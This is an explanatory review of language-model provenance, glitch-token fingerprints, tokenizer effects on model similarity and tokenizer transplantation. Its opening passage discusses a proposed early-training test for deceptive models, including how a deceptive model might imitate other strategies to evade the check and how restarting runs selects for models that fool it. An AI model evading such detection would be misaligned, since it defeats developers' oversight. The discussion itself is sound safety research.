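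Strange inputs may help reveal a model's strategy because the same computation produces both its sensible and its nonsensical answers. Models with different strategies give the same answers where the training data forces them to, but they may respond differently to a glitch token. Developers could record how small, safe models with undesirable strategies typically respond, then test a large model early in its training and stop the run if it responds the same way. This would work only if larger models develop few entirely new strategies.

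jdp gave three reasons why a deceptive model would find it hard to evade the check. A model that refused to guess about unfamiliar inputs would perform worse in training. To imitate another strategy's errors, it would have to simulate that strategy in detail, which should be beyond a model at an early stage. And since developers would stop a run that failed, the model would have no opportunity to learn from the failure.

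Commenters questioned nearly every part of this. The initialization may have little influence on whether a model becomes deceptive, compared with the rest of the training set-up. Deceptive models may not all respond alike, so a new kind could go unnoticed. Developers would also need an example model that is deceptive but not yet dangerous, which may be hard to produce.

Developers who restart training until a model passes the test are also selecting for models that fool it. Suppose the test catches 95% of deceptive models and never rejects an honest one. About 5% of the models that pass will be deceptive if half of all runs produce deceptive models, and about 83% will be if 99% of runs do.

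The most serious objection is that the experiment distinguished base models, perhaps by accidental differences in the initial values of some embedding rows, and such differences need not affect how a model reasons. Suzuki and colleagues found something similar in three models that differed in both initialization and data order. A classifier could tell their texts apart 46% of the time, yet the models' scores on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, were 52.2%, 51.4% and 52.0%. A useful test for deception would have to ignore harmless differences like these, so being more sensitive to the random seed would make it worse.

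Supporters of the idea agreed it could fail in these ways but argued that trying it would be informative whatever the outcome. A suitable experiment would use models with known procedures, such as the small transformers that sort or count in Sun and Toneva's study. If models with the same procedure but different seeds gave similar answers to untrained tokens, this would support jdp. If the answers grouped the models by seed instead, they would be useful only for tracing ancestry. janus's results fit both possibilities, because models with the same base share both a seed and most of their learned computations.

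### Fingerprints that developers plant

A developer can also teach a model a particular response to glitch tokens. In *UTF*, Cai, Yu and colleagues (2024) find under-trained tokens with Land and Bartolo's method. They string together 11 to 15 of these tokens as a trigger and five more as the answer, then fine-tune the model on this one pair. To test a suspect model later, the developer sends it the trigger and checks whether the planted answer comes back, which requires only text access.

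Under-trained tokens suit this purpose because the model has learned little about them that could interfere, and later fine-tuning will rarely affect them. In four models with about seven billion parameters, the trigger always produced the planted answer. Training took 6 to 26 minutes. One of the models, Llama-2-7B-chat, still gave the answer after fine-tuning on any of four other datasets.

Cai and colleagues also sent each marked model 500 random token sequences to see whether anything besides the trigger would produce the answer. None did in two of the models, but about 3% did in a third and 5.6% did in Llama-2-7B-chat. When they instead chose the trigger and answer tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, 92.6% of the sequences produced the answer in Llama-2-7B-chat, and two of the other models never learned the pair.

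These rates measure how often a marked model is triggered by accident, not how often an unrelated developer would be wrongly accused. For that to happen, the developer's model would have to produce five specific rare tokens in the right order without having learned them, so a correct answer is much stronger evidence of shared weights than an untaught substitution like "distribute". Copying the tokenizer would not copy the planted pair, because the pair exists only in the weights.

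But a developer has to plant the fingerprint before releasing the model, so the method cannot help an outsider work out the ancestry of models already in use. Someone who knows the method can also search for the trigger. A repair like GlitchPatch might disable the fingerprint without any search, since it replaces glitch token IDs before the model receives them.

A developer who has not planted anything in a model may still be able to use private training records to identify models derived from it. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test for correlation between a suspect model's behaviour and the order of the developer's training examples. An independently trained model should show no such correlation, so the developer can set the rate of false accusations in advance.

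### What an outsider can still do through an API

Nobody can repeat the 2023 experiment exactly, because OpenAI has withdrawn the models. A new version would need access to the possible base models, but developers of closed models usually offer only the finished assistants. A new version is therefore most practical when the suspected base is an open model. *Stemma*, the provenance test by Zhang and colleagues, is designed for this situation. It uses the source model's token scores to construct its questions but needs only text replies from the suspect model.

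The second requirement is access to token probabilities. janus could look up a chosen token even when a model gave it almost no probability. An API that returns only the five most likely tokens, as GPT-4's did in Waligóra's search, would show "dis" and "dist" for a model like code-davinci-002. It would probably not show the 0.30% that linked ada to text-ada-001.

If the API returns no probabilities, an outsider can estimate them by asking the same question many times at temperature 1. This would be enough for the clear matches. In 100 replies from curie, there would be a 94% chance that at least one starts with "Go", compared with less than 1% for the next-best base model. For the weak match between ada and text-ada-001, an outsider would need roughly 46,000 replies from each of the two leading base models to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between them.

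Some services now also restrict the sampling settings. *The Deterministic Seed Your Eval Suite Set That Your Provider Quietly Ignored* (tianpan.co, 2026) reports that Anthropic's API returns an error if a request to Claude Opus 4.7 sets a temperature other than the default. Some providers also accept a sampling seed, which is meant to make replies repeatable, and then ignore it. Repeated sampling can work without a fixed seed, but the outsider has to treat each reply as one random draw rather than the model's definite answer.

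An outsider can still compare two closed assistants using text alone, by asking both to repeat a long list of glitch tokens from their shared vocabulary and counting how often they give the same wrong word. An unrelated model with the same vocabulary should serve as a control, because some substitutions follow from the spelling of a fragment, as when DeepSeek-V3 completed "CHANTABILITY" to "MERCHANTABILITY". A low count would not rule out a common base, since text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 share one but gave different answers to the best-known glitch token.

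## Do models with the same tokenizer behave more alike?

Two models with the same tokenizer receive any given text as the same sequence of token IDs, which might by itself make them behave more alike. Researchers can look for this effect by checking whether, across many existing models, pairs with the same tokenizer agree more often than other pairs. But these pairs often also share a developer, an architecture and much of their training text, so the tokenizer's effect is hard to isolate.

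### What comes after a repeated token

Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token*, compared 19 open models from 11 families, with seven groups of tokenizers among them. The input is a single token written twice. For each token *t*, Vera Zúñiga recorded the token that the model considers most likely to come next:

*d*(*t*) = arg maxₓ *p*(*x* | *t*, *t*)

For example, one model might predict a third "hug" after "hug hug", while another might predict a comma. The test uses no sampling or written instructions, so prompt wording cannot influence the result.

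The same token ID can stand for different strings in different vocabularies, so Vera Zúñiga compared the predictions as strings and used only inputs that are a single token in every model. This left 3,355 strings, mostly common English words. The comparison leaves out every string that at least one tokenizer splits, and a tokenizer effect would be most likely to appear in those strings.

The first version of the measure failed. It recorded only which tokens a model repeats a third time, then counted the strings on which two models differ. If *A* and *B* are the sets of tokens that the two models repeat, this distance is

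*H* = |*A*| + |*B*| − 2|*A* ∩ *B*|

When two sets share few members, the distance *H* depends mostly on their sizes. Among the 12 models trained on The Pile, the combined size of the two sets explained about 83% of the variation in *H*. RWKV-4 169M differed on 412 strings from RWKV-4 430M, which is in the same family, but on only 69 from Pythia-1B, which is not. Yet in proportion to size, its set overlapped slightly more with that of RWKV-4 430M. Only seven of the 12 models had a member of their own family as their closest match.

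The second version leaves out the tokens that a model repeats and looks only at what it predicts after the remaining ones. Two models agree on a token if they predict the same string after it. The table shows how often Pythia-410M agreed with other versions of itself and with three other models. All of them were trained on The Pile. RWKV and Mamba are recurrent models, which carry a fixed-size summary from one token to the next instead of using attention to look back at earlier tokens.

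| Compared with Pythia-410M | Tokenizer | Architecture | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same weights at lower numeric precision | same | transformer | 71% |
| Pythia-410M trained without duplicate documents | same | transformer | 64% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | GPT-2's | transformer | 39% |
| Mamba 370M | same | recurrent | 35% |
| RWKV-4 430M | same | recurrent | 34% |

Some agreement is inevitable because every model often predicts common tokens. Vera Zúñiga estimated the size of this effect for the two separately trained Pythia models by replacing each prediction with another token of similar frequency. Agreement fell from 64% to 14%.

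GPT-Neo agreed with Pythia slightly more often than Mamba and RWKV did, even though only Mamba and RWKV share Pythia's vocabulary. In these three comparisons, sharing an architecture or a developer seems to have mattered at least as much as sharing a tokenizer. The models also differ in size, so the small gaps may have other causes.

Of the full set of 19 models, 12 had at least one relative in the set, and for 10 of those the closest match was from the same family. Guessing would succeed about 14% of the time, since each of the 12 has on average 2.5 relatives among the other 18 models. In the earlier round with 12 models, both errors were Mamba models whose closest match was an RWKV model. Their common recurrent design is a likelier explanation than their common tokenizer, because the Pythia models use that tokenizer too. However, only four recurrent models were tested.

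### Why the two effects overlap

Vera Zúñiga found that average agreement was 0.20 higher for pairs from the same family and 0.12 higher for pairs with the same tokenizer. These numbers cannot simply be read as separate effects, because models from the same family usually have the same tokenizer. An invented set of 100 pairs shows the problem:

| Pairs | Number | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
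| Same family, same tokenizer | 20 | 50% |
| Different families, same tokenizer | 20 | 30% |
| Different families, different tokenizers | 60 | 30% |

In this example, models from different families agree 30% of the time whether or not they share a tokenizer. But the 40 pairs with the same tokenizer agree 40% of the time on average, 10 percentage points more than the rest, because half of them are also from the same family. Pairs from the same family agree 20 points more often than pairs from different families. Both differences are close to the real ones, so the measured tokenizer difference of 0.12 could come largely from family.

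The informative comparison is between the second and third rows, but Vera Zúñiga reports only the overall differences. The paper concludes that family predicts agreement better than the tokenizer does, but that seven tokenizer groups are too few to say that the tokenizer contributes nothing.

The measure is also sensitive to the numeric precision at which a model runs. Lowering it from 32 to 16 bits changed 2% of the predictions in one model and 80% in another. Rounding Pythia-410M's weights to 8 bits left 90% of its predictions unchanged, but rounding them to 4 bits left at most 18% unchanged. When Vera Zúñiga kept only confident predictions, the measure became stable but most of the differences between models disappeared, because both the noise and those differences came from near-ties. A low score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the precision at which a service runs its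 model.

### The twenty likeliest next tokens

In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) ran a more conventional test with ordinary prompts. They gave 250 unfinished texts to 32 open models from nine developer families. The prompts include "The capital of Burkina Faso is", the first lines of Python functions and questions in Chinese. For each prompt, they took the model's 20 most likely next tokens, converted them to strings and removed any spaces around them.

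They compared two models' lists *A* and *B* by Jaccard overlap, which is the number of strings in both lists divided by the number of different strings in either:

*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

If two lists of 20 have 10 strings in common, they contain 30 different strings, so the overlap is 10/30, or 0.33. The score for a pair of models, *S*, is the average overlap over all prompts.

Wu and colleagues first discard tokens whose output rows are longer than five times the median length or shorter than a fifth of it, to keep glitch tokens out of the lists. This removes at most 1.6% of a vocabulary and hardly changes the results, because such tokens almost never reach the top 100.

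A shared vocabulary can raise the score for reasons unrelated to the prompt. Words such as "the" appear in many lists, and two models with the same tokenizer also have the same common word fragments. To estimate this background, Wu and colleagues deliberately mismatch the prompts. They compare one model's list for the Burkina Faso prompt with the other model's list for, say, a line of code, and repeat this for 200 random combinations. The average of these scores, *S*₀, is the overlap that remains when the prompts have nothing to do with each other. The corrected score is

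*E* = *S* − *S*₀

At a layer near the end of the network, the background averaged 0.089 for pairs with the same tokenizer and 0.054 for pairs with different ones. Random lists would have an overlap of only roughly 0.0001, so nearly all of the background comes from tokens that are common everywhere.

The correction does not help when two models predict the same word but begin it with different tokens. With the two toy vocabularies from the first section, both models might predict "pun" next, but one would list "pun" and the other "p". The overlap would not count this agreement, so scores between models with different tokenizers are probably too low.

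### Same data with the same or another tokenizer

Wu and colleagues wanted to separate training data from the other things models share, so they compared several models trained on The Pile. This table gives the corrected scores for the final output.

| Pair | Tokenizer | Other main differences | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia models of different sizes | same | size | 0.43 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B and Pythia | same | project | 0.43 |
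| RWKV-4 and Pythia | same | architecture | 0.43 |
| Cerebras-GPT and Pythia | different | developer, training recipe | 0.35 |
| No documented relationship | varies | data and most other things | 0.15 |

Wu and colleagues are inconsistent about whether RWKV and Pythia share a tokenizer. They write that the two differ in both tokenizer and architecture, but their table lists architecture as the only main difference, and in their discussion they treat 0.43 as the score for pairs with the same tokenizer.

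Other sources confirm the table. Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) write in *NinaXander* that RWKV-4-Raven-7B uses the GPT-NeoX-20B tokenizer, as Pythia does. Raven is a further-trained version of RWKV-4-Pile-7B, one of the two RWKV models that Wu and colleagues tested. In 2023 a Hugging Face employee replaced the tokenizer file in a copy of the 7B Pile model because RWKV uses the same tokenizer as GPT-NeoX (ybelkada, *Upload tokenizer*, 2023). The RWKV project kept this tokenizer for later models trained on The Pile, according to *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (2025).

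The RWKV result is therefore evidence that the similarity persists when the architecture changes, but only the Cerebras-GPT comparison tests whether it persists when the tokenizer changes. Cerebras-GPT uses GPT-2's vocabulary, which is about as large as GPT-NeoX's but can split text very differently. In an example from *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), the same web-page code takes 430 tokens with GPT-2's tokenizer and 257 with GPT-NeoX's.

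Models trained on The Pile scored 0.28 higher in similarity than unrelated models when they shared a tokenizer, and 0.20 higher when they didn't, so about 70% of the extra similarity remained. The 0.08 difference can't be attributed to the tokenizer alone, because Cerebras-GPT, which uses the different tokenizer, also has a different developer and training recipe, and the method misses some agreement between models with different vocabularies.

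The evidence that training data matters is stronger, since the similarity appears before the models can answer many factual prompts. After 0.7% of their training, the corrected score between Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B was already 0.25, while the right answer was among the 20 most likely tokens for only 2% of the factual prompts. The similarity therefore cannot come mainly from both models being right. However, they also shared a tokenizer throughout training, so the timing does not separate the effect of data from that of vocabulary.

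### Comparisons with the tokenizer held constant

Comparing only models with nearly the same vocabulary can show what else predicts their similarity. Sixteen of the 32 models are from Alibaba's Qwen line or build on it, and they share the core of one BPE vocabulary. Wu and colleagues divided them into groups such as Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and the versions that DeepSeek trained to imitate its R1 model.

A pair from the same group scored higher than a pair from different groups 73% of the time among the Qwen models and 86% of the time across the whole set, compared with 50% for guessing. The Qwen result shows that the groups behave differently even when the tokenizer is almost constant. It is unsurprisingly the lower of the two, because the Qwen models all come from related developers or weights and are harder to tell apart.

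One of the R1 imitations, built on the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, shows the same thing. Guessing its base from tokenizer and size wrongly gave the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, while comparing predictions ranked the right base first. Wu and colleagues tested five imitations, and this was the only one for which comparing predictions ranked the base first. For the other four, the base came second, behind a close relative.

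DeepSeek-V3, queried through its API, was also compared with 13 local models that don't use its tokenizer. InternLM2.5, from another Chinese developer, chose the same first token as DeepSeek-V3 for 85% of the prompts, while Mistral-7B did so for 53%. Llama-3.1-8B matched DeepSeek-V3 on 69%, and a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained further to imitate R1 matched it on 79%. That version kept Llama's vocabulary, so the 10-point gain must come from the further training.

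No two of these models are from the same lineage group but have different tokenizers, so Wu and colleagues could not run the opposite test and measure how much similarity a family keeps when its tokenizer changes. That test requires models trained the same way except for the tokenizer.

High scores can also mislead when similarity has more than one cause. GPT-2 XL and Meta's OPT-6.7B have an uncorrected score of 0.40, close to the average of 0.39 for fine-tuned models and their bases, although neither was trained from the other's weights. Wu and colleagues attribute the similarity to overlapping web text, but OPT also uses GPT-2's vocabulary, and the uncorrected score cannot show how much each contributes.

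### Models that share both data and tokenizer

Models that share a tokenizer and training text can still be told apart to some degree. Suzuki and colleagues used a classifier to find faint traces of the initialization in generated text. They also tried the classifier on models that differ in other ways.

| Models | What differs | Correct | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six public models with about 7 billion parameters | developer, data and most other things | 85.0% | 16.7% |
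| Three models trained for the study | number of parameters | 55.6% | 33.3% |
| Three models trained for the study | learning rate | 49.4% | 33.3% |
| Three models trained for the study | weight decay | 43.0% | 33.3% |

The models trained for the study all used Llama 2's tokenizer and the same text. They were much harder to tell apart than the public models but never became indistinguishable. A simpler classifier, which only counted tokens, revealed what distinguished the public models. Mistral's texts contained many Markdown headings, and those of the Japanese model Sarashina2 contained runs of "XXXX", a common way to mask phone numbers and email addresses. These patterns probably come from how each developer selected and cleaned the training text.

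Suzuki and colleagues never varied the tokenizer on its own, so these results limit what a shared tokenizer can explain but do not measure its effect. The public models differ in both tokenizer and data, and the others have the same tokenizer and data.

Longer training reduced the differences caused by data order, as it did those caused by initialization. The conference abstract *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity* reports a similar convergence among 1.7-billion-parameter models that differed in initialization, data order or which part of the data they received.

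### The same odd definition in many families

Unrelated models can also agree on something so odd that a common origin seems the only explanation. Watkins, one of the two researchers who published the first list of glitch tokens, describes such a case in *What's up with all the non-Mormons*. Watkins chose random points in the embedding spaces of 16 base models, including versions of GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia, Mistral, OpenLLaMA and StableLM, then inserted each point into a prompt in place of a token and asked the model to define it.

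These points belong to no token, so there was nothing to define. But eight of the models at some point defined one as a person "not a member of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints", ten as a person not a member of the Church of England, and nine as a person not a member of the clergy. Other recurring themes were royal families, small round objects and holes.

Watkins got similar answers by asking models to define an empty pair of quotation marks, which uses only ordinary tokens, so the artificial vectors were not the cause. Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-12B gave the Latter-day Saints definition. GPT-2 XL, OpenLLaMA-7B v2 and the base version of GPT-4 all mentioned the clergy. These models do not all share a tokenizer, a developer or weights.

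Watkins offers no firm explanation, but a commenter suggested a plausible one. The models were mostly choosing the most likely token at each step. A vague definition of an unknown noun might well start with "a person who is not a member of", and once the text reaches "a member of the Church of", few continuations are common. With a longer prompt and some randomness, GPT-4's base version continued with the Latter-day Saints in over 30% of its answers and with England in almost all the others.

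If this is right, two models need to agree at only a few uncertain points to produce the same long sentence, and the remaining words follow almost automatically. Treating each of the 16 words as an independent coincidence would therefore greatly overestimate the evidence for a common origin. Overlapping web text could also lead models to favour the same phrases. One commenter tried a small model trained mainly on synthetic text, and it instead defined the empty quotation marks as a set of mathematical functions. That fits this explanation, though it is only one reply.

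The form of the question also affects the answer. When Watkins replaced the double quotation marks in the GPT-4 prompt with single ones, the references to Latter-day Saints disappeared.

Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure*, gives a more technical example of a regularity created by the test itself. The experiment arranged tokens in a ring and had a model repeatedly replace each one based on its neighbours. With little randomness, one token took over most of the ring in Pythia-410M. The change was so sharp that Vera Zúñiga could locate it to three decimal places and believed for four months that it revealed something about language models. But putting a single beginning-of-text token before the neighbours reduced the dominant token's share from 74% to 24%, with no change to the model.

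Vera Zúñiga's remedy is to change the model while keeping the test the same, then change the test while keeping the model the same. A result that changes only when the test changes is not evidence about the model. This check matters especially for closed models, because a chat template always puts extra tokens around the user's text, so the same weights could give different results through an API and on a researcher's own computer.

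### Similar predictions from different networks

Similarity scores show little about how models compute. RWKV is a recurrent model and Pythia is a transformer, yet their corrected score of 0.43 is the same as the score between Pythia models of different sizes. A model's vocabulary doesn't indicate its architecture either, since Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash combined an existing tokenizer with a new architecture.

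Wu and colleagues state that if two different histories can lead to the same outputs, no score calculated from those outputs can distinguish the histories. They apply this to inherited weights and overlapping training data, but the same reasoning applies to mechanisms, as with Sun and Toneva's small transformers that sort or count.

The pattern is also less consistent inside the network than in the final predictions. Wu and colleagues converted intermediate vectors into token scores and repeated their comparison at several depths. A quarter of the way through the network, a pair from the same group scored higher than a pair from different groups 72% of the time, compared with 90% at the output. The lower figure could mean that related models compute differently in their early layers, but the output table may simply be a poor way to read those vectors. Either way, a score taken at the output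 cannot replace a comparison of the earlier layers.

Kotama and colleagues tested more directly how far the internal vectors of RWKV and Pythia correspond. They chose two fine-tuned models with the same tokenizer, 32 layers each and vectors of the same length, whose base models were both trained on The Pile. They tried to run the first layers of one model followed by the remaining layers of the other. Since each model represents information in its own coordinates, they trained an adapter to translate the first model's vectors into the second's coordinates.

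Even two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons would need an adapter, so needing one does not show that the mechanisms differ. How well the combined models worked after translation is better evidence. They wrote grammatical text and answered multiple-choice questions, so some of the information was compatible. One with five layers from Pythia and 27 from RWKV was about as accurate as RWKV alone. However, no combination matched Pythia's accuracy, and the combined models' predictions were much worse on Wikipedia articles, a kind of text the adapter was not trained on.

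## What stays the same when only the tokenizer is changed?

In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 models that differ only in their tokenizers. Other researchers have put a new tokenizer into a trained model, or kept the tokenizer and changed the random starting weights.

### Fourteen matched models

All 14 models have the same architecture, with about a billion parameters outside the embedding tables. They trained on about 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. Each uses a different published tokenizer. The byte-based ByT5 tokenizer has the smallest vocabulary, with 259 entries, and the largest vocabularies have more than 256,000.

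Different tokenizers give the same string different IDs, so using the same random seed would not have given a string the same starting row in every model. Altıntaş and colleagues therefore merged the 14 vocabularies into one list and assigned each string a single starting row, shared by every model with that string in its vocabulary.

The amount of text still varied, because each model trained on the same number of tokens and some tokenizers fit more text into each token. The ByT5 model trained on about 100 GB and the Gemma 2 model on 471 GB. The researchers also trained four models on equal amounts of text, and found that the amount affected accuracy on ordinary questions but did not explain the differences in how well the models handled altered ones.

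The altered questions are the main test. Altıntaş and colleagues started from 40 easy questions, such as the capital of France. Native speakers translated them and changed them in ways that real users might, for instance by typing Turkish on an English keyboard. Further questions cover arithmetic and science. For each kind of change, the researchers calculated the relative loss of accuracy:

*D* = (*A*_original − *A*_altered) / *A*_original

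A model that falls from 80% to 60% has a loss of 0.25.

| Change to the question | Average loss | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign keyboard or Latin spelling, other languages | 0.31 | 0.23 (TokenMonster) | 0.36 (Qwen3) |
| Accents and optional marks, other languages | 0.44 | 0.33 (TokenMonster) | 0.55 (Llama 3.2) |
| Spelling and grammar mistakes, English | 0.11 | 0.04 (ByT5) | 0.18 (Tekken) |
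| Typos, spacing and scanning errors, English | 0.15 | 0.10 (TokenMonster) | 0.19 (Aya) |
| Scientific notation and diagrams, English | 0.28 | 0.10 (TokenMonster) | 0.43 (Tekken) |
| Decorative Unicode characters, English | 0.53 | 0.11 (XGLM) | 0.61 (Comma, mBERT) |
| All changes | 0.24 | 0.17 (TokenMonster) | 0.27 (Tekken) |

The largest gap arises because XGLM's tokenizer converts decorative characters to plain ones before it splits the text, so the model receives nearly the same tokens as for the original question. The other tokenizers pass on unfamiliar pieces. Small errors can also produce unfamiliar pieces. When a space is misplaced in the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" ("day count"), Llama 3.2's tokenizer produces "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı".

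TokenMonster did best overall with a vocabulary of 32,000 entries built only from English text, although its model was less accurate on the unaltered questions. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that its consistency helps. TokenMonster treats a word the same with or without a space in front, while many tokenizers have separate entries for "hello" and " hello".

They conclude that tokenizer design affects robustness more than model size or training does, but their figures support a weaker claim. Thirteen of the 14 tokenizers, all except TokenMonster, had average losses between 0.22 and 0.27. With Llama 3.2's tokenizer, the loss was 0.26 for the one-billion-parameter model and 0.22 for a seven-billion-parameter model, so size made nearly as much difference as the choice among those 13 tokenizers.

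The researchers selected questions that most of the models could answer, so the good scores on the original questions do not show that the tokenizer leaves a model's knowledge unchanged. The models differed noticeably on standard benchmarks. *TokSuite* also compares only the models' answers, not their internal computations.

### Giving a finished model a new vocabulary

Replacing a trained model's tokenizer tests the inner layers more directly, because only the embedding tables have to change. The difficulty is finding rows for tokens the model has never seen.

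Minixhofer, Ponti and Vulić (2024), in *Zero-Shot Tokenizer Transfer*, trained a second network, a hypernetwork, to predict these rows. It splits each new token with the old tokenizer, looks up the old rows of the pieces and uses them to compute an input row and an output row for the new token. Once trained, it can do this for any tokenizer. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) improved the hypernetwork by training it to reproduce the original model's behaviour rather than just to predict text. This raised accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, from 67.5% to 74.0% after a switch to another Mistral tokenizer.

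A simpler method needs no training at all. Goddard and Fernandes Neto (2025), in *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, take the new tokenizer from a donor model that already has a row for each of its tokens. They cannot copy those rows, because two separately trained models use different coordinates. Instead, they describe each new token in terms of tokens that both models have:

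1. For a token in both vocabularies, keep the old model's row.
2. For a new token *t*, take its row *d*ₜ in the donor's table and find the shared token whose row matches it best.
3. Give that token a weight, subtract its contribution and find the shared token that best matches what remains. Recalculate all the weights after each addition, and stop after 64 tokens.
4. Apply the same weights to the old model's rows for those shared tokens.

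In symbols, with *b* for rows of the old model and *j* running over the chosen shared tokens:

*d*ₜ ≈ Σⱼ αⱼ *d*ⱼ

*b*ₜ = Σⱼ αⱼ *b*ⱼ

Suppose "hugs" is a new token, "hug" and "s" are shared, and each token's row has two numbers. In the donor's table, "hug" is (1, 0), "s" is (0, 1) and "hugs" is (0.9, 0.4), so "hugs" is 0.9 times "hug" plus 0.4 times "s". If the old model has (0, 2) for "hug" and (−1, 1) for "s", the same weights give it a new row of (−0.4, 2.2) for "hugs". In a real case, the Portuguese token " várias" ("several") got its largest weights from " varias", " varios" and " diversas".

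The method assumes that tokens have similar positions relative to each other in both tables, so that a rotation would roughly turn one table into the other. Goddard and Fernandes Neto cite earlier evidence for this but do not prove that it holds in general. If it does, independently trained models share these relative positions in their embedding layers, even though their individual rows look unrelated.

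The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after two transplants, with no retraining.

| Test | Mistral NeMo 12B | With Llama 3's tokenizer | Qwen2.5 7B | With Mistral NeMo's tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 64.5 | 62.2 | 72.0 | 70.6 |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 58.1 | 52.7 | 51.4 | 48.7 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 78.2 | 69.0 | 71.7 | 64.0 |
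| Examination questions (AGIEval) | 37.5 | 31.6 | 56.4 | 44.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 55.9 | 14.6 | 82.6 | 78.0 |

Mistral NeMo and Qwen2.5 both kept most of their general knowledge, but Mistral NeMo lost most of its arithmetic ability. Goddard and Fernandes Neto attribute this to how the tokenizers split numbers. Both models learned numbers one digit at a time, while Llama 3's tokenizer splits "1234" into "123" and "4". After a transplant between these two ways of splitting numbers, models often gave one-digit answers to problems that needed longer ones. Qwen2.5 kept its single-digit splitting and lost only 4.6 percentage points. The two cases also differ in the model and in how much the vocabularies overlap, but the contrast is large enough to make digit splitting a likely cause.

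The calculated rows account for only part of the performance that survived. When the researchers set the rows for all new tokens to zero, Mistral NeMo still scored 58.5% on MMLU, because about 54% of the new vocabulary consisted of shared tokens that kept their old rows. With zeros, Qwen2.5 scored 77.8% on GSM8K, almost the same as with the calculated rows.

Further training can repair part of the damage. After a one-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with Qwen2.5's tokenizer was trained on two billion more tokens, its MMLU score rose from 36.4% to 37.3%, slightly above the original model's 36.7%. It also regained most of its lost accuracy in predicting Wikipedia text. But its score on XNLI, a test of reasoning in several languages, stayed at 34%, below the original model's 41%, perhaps because the additional text was all English.

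Developers already transplant tokenizers. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) reports replacing the 151,000-entry vocabulary of three Qwen3 models with a Portuguese one of 49,000 entries. The models kept much of their ability on harder benchmarks but lost some on easier ones that depend more on predicting text well. Their inner weights come from Qwen3, but comparing tokenizers would not reveal this.

### From tokens to bytes

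The Allen Institute for AI has gone further and removed the token vocabulary from the model's output. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) converted Olmo 3 7B into a model that reads and writes bytes. A small network reads the bytes and groups them into patches, each represented by one vector. Olmo's original transformer layers process the patches, and another small network turns the results back into bytes. The input side still uses Olmo's old token rows as additional information, although the researchers write that a larger input network could replace them.

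The conversion has two stages. During the first, Olmo's inner layers stay frozen while the new parts learn to imitate the old tokenizer and embedding tables. The training has three goals:

- The patches should end where Olmo's tokens ended. The new model soon gets more than 99% of these decisions right.
- After passing through the first four frozen layers, each patch should have nearly the same vector as the corresponding token would have had.
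- The probability of the bytes in a patch should equal the probability that Olmo gave to the token.

The first stage takes 9.8 billion tokens. The second stage trains the whole model on another 39.3 billion, less than 1% of a typical pretraining budget.

| Ability | Olmo 3 7B | Bolmo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about characters in words | 56.0 | 75.1 |
| Programming | 39.5 | 40.7 |
| Mathematics | 55.3 | 48.9 |
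| Multiple-choice questions, science and technology | 66.3 | 65.5 |
| Multiple-choice questions, other subjects | 77.7 | 75.8 |
| Questions with free answers | 72.4 | 70.9 |

Minixhofer and colleagues attribute most of the losses to the additional training, because Olmo 3 also lost ability when they trained it on the same data. Part of the gain on character tasks comes from exercises in that data, but Bolmo still did better than the Olmo 3 model that was also trained on them.

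The researchers then tested whether Bolmo's inner layers remained compatible with Olmo's. They took a version of Olmo 3 that had learned to follow instructions, subtracted the base model's weights from its weights, and added the difference to Bolmo's inner layers:

*W*_new = *W*_Bolmo + (*W*_instruct − *W*_base)

Bolmo's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 31.1% to 67.4% without further training when the weight changes from Olmo's instruction training were added to its layers. The instruction-following Olmo scored 66.9%. Changes learned with one vocabulary therefore worked in layers that had since adapted to bytes. This method does not work for every model, because some post-trained layers depend on changes in their own embedding tables.

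Bolmo shows that transformer layers do not need token IDs. It is weaker evidence that they can do without the old token boundaries, because the conversion deliberately preserved those boundaries. Mistral NeMo's arithmetic suggests that boundaries can matter a great deal. In further tests with a smaller Bolmo model, the researchers merged patches into longer ones. The model's performance declined gradually, so its inner layers can adapt to new boundaries if they train on them.

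### Where a model joins tokens into words

Inner layers may be able to work with different tokens because the early layers combine them first, a process researchers call detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to a 2022 study that found neurons responding to "Libertarian", which the tokenizer had split into "Libert" and "arian".

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested whether a single vector from a model's intermediate layer was enough to recover a whole word that had been split into several tokens. They describe the stored words as an inner lexicon, which can include words that have no token of their own.

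Finding a word in a vector does not show which part of the network put it there. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) used activation patching, which copies an internal vector from one run of a model into another to see what changes. For English words in Llama-2-7B, they found that the network builds the word in two steps within layer 1. They found the same two steps in twelve models from eight families, but spread over different depths.

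The number of layers a model needed to join tokens depended on how it represents their order. Models with rotary encoding, which rotates vectors by an angle that depends on their position, needed one to five layers, while models that learn a separate vector for every position needed five to ten. GPT-2 learns such vectors and GPT-J uses rotary encoding, so they would probably join tokens at different depths even though they have the same tokenizer.

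Busigin and Pinter can also predict from early activations whether a model has successfully joined the pieces of a word. Their probe scored between 0.94 and 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model evidently fails to join some words, so later layers may still receive fragments. Numbers could be harder to join than words, since "123" and "4" have to be combined by place value and not just recognised as a familiar unit.

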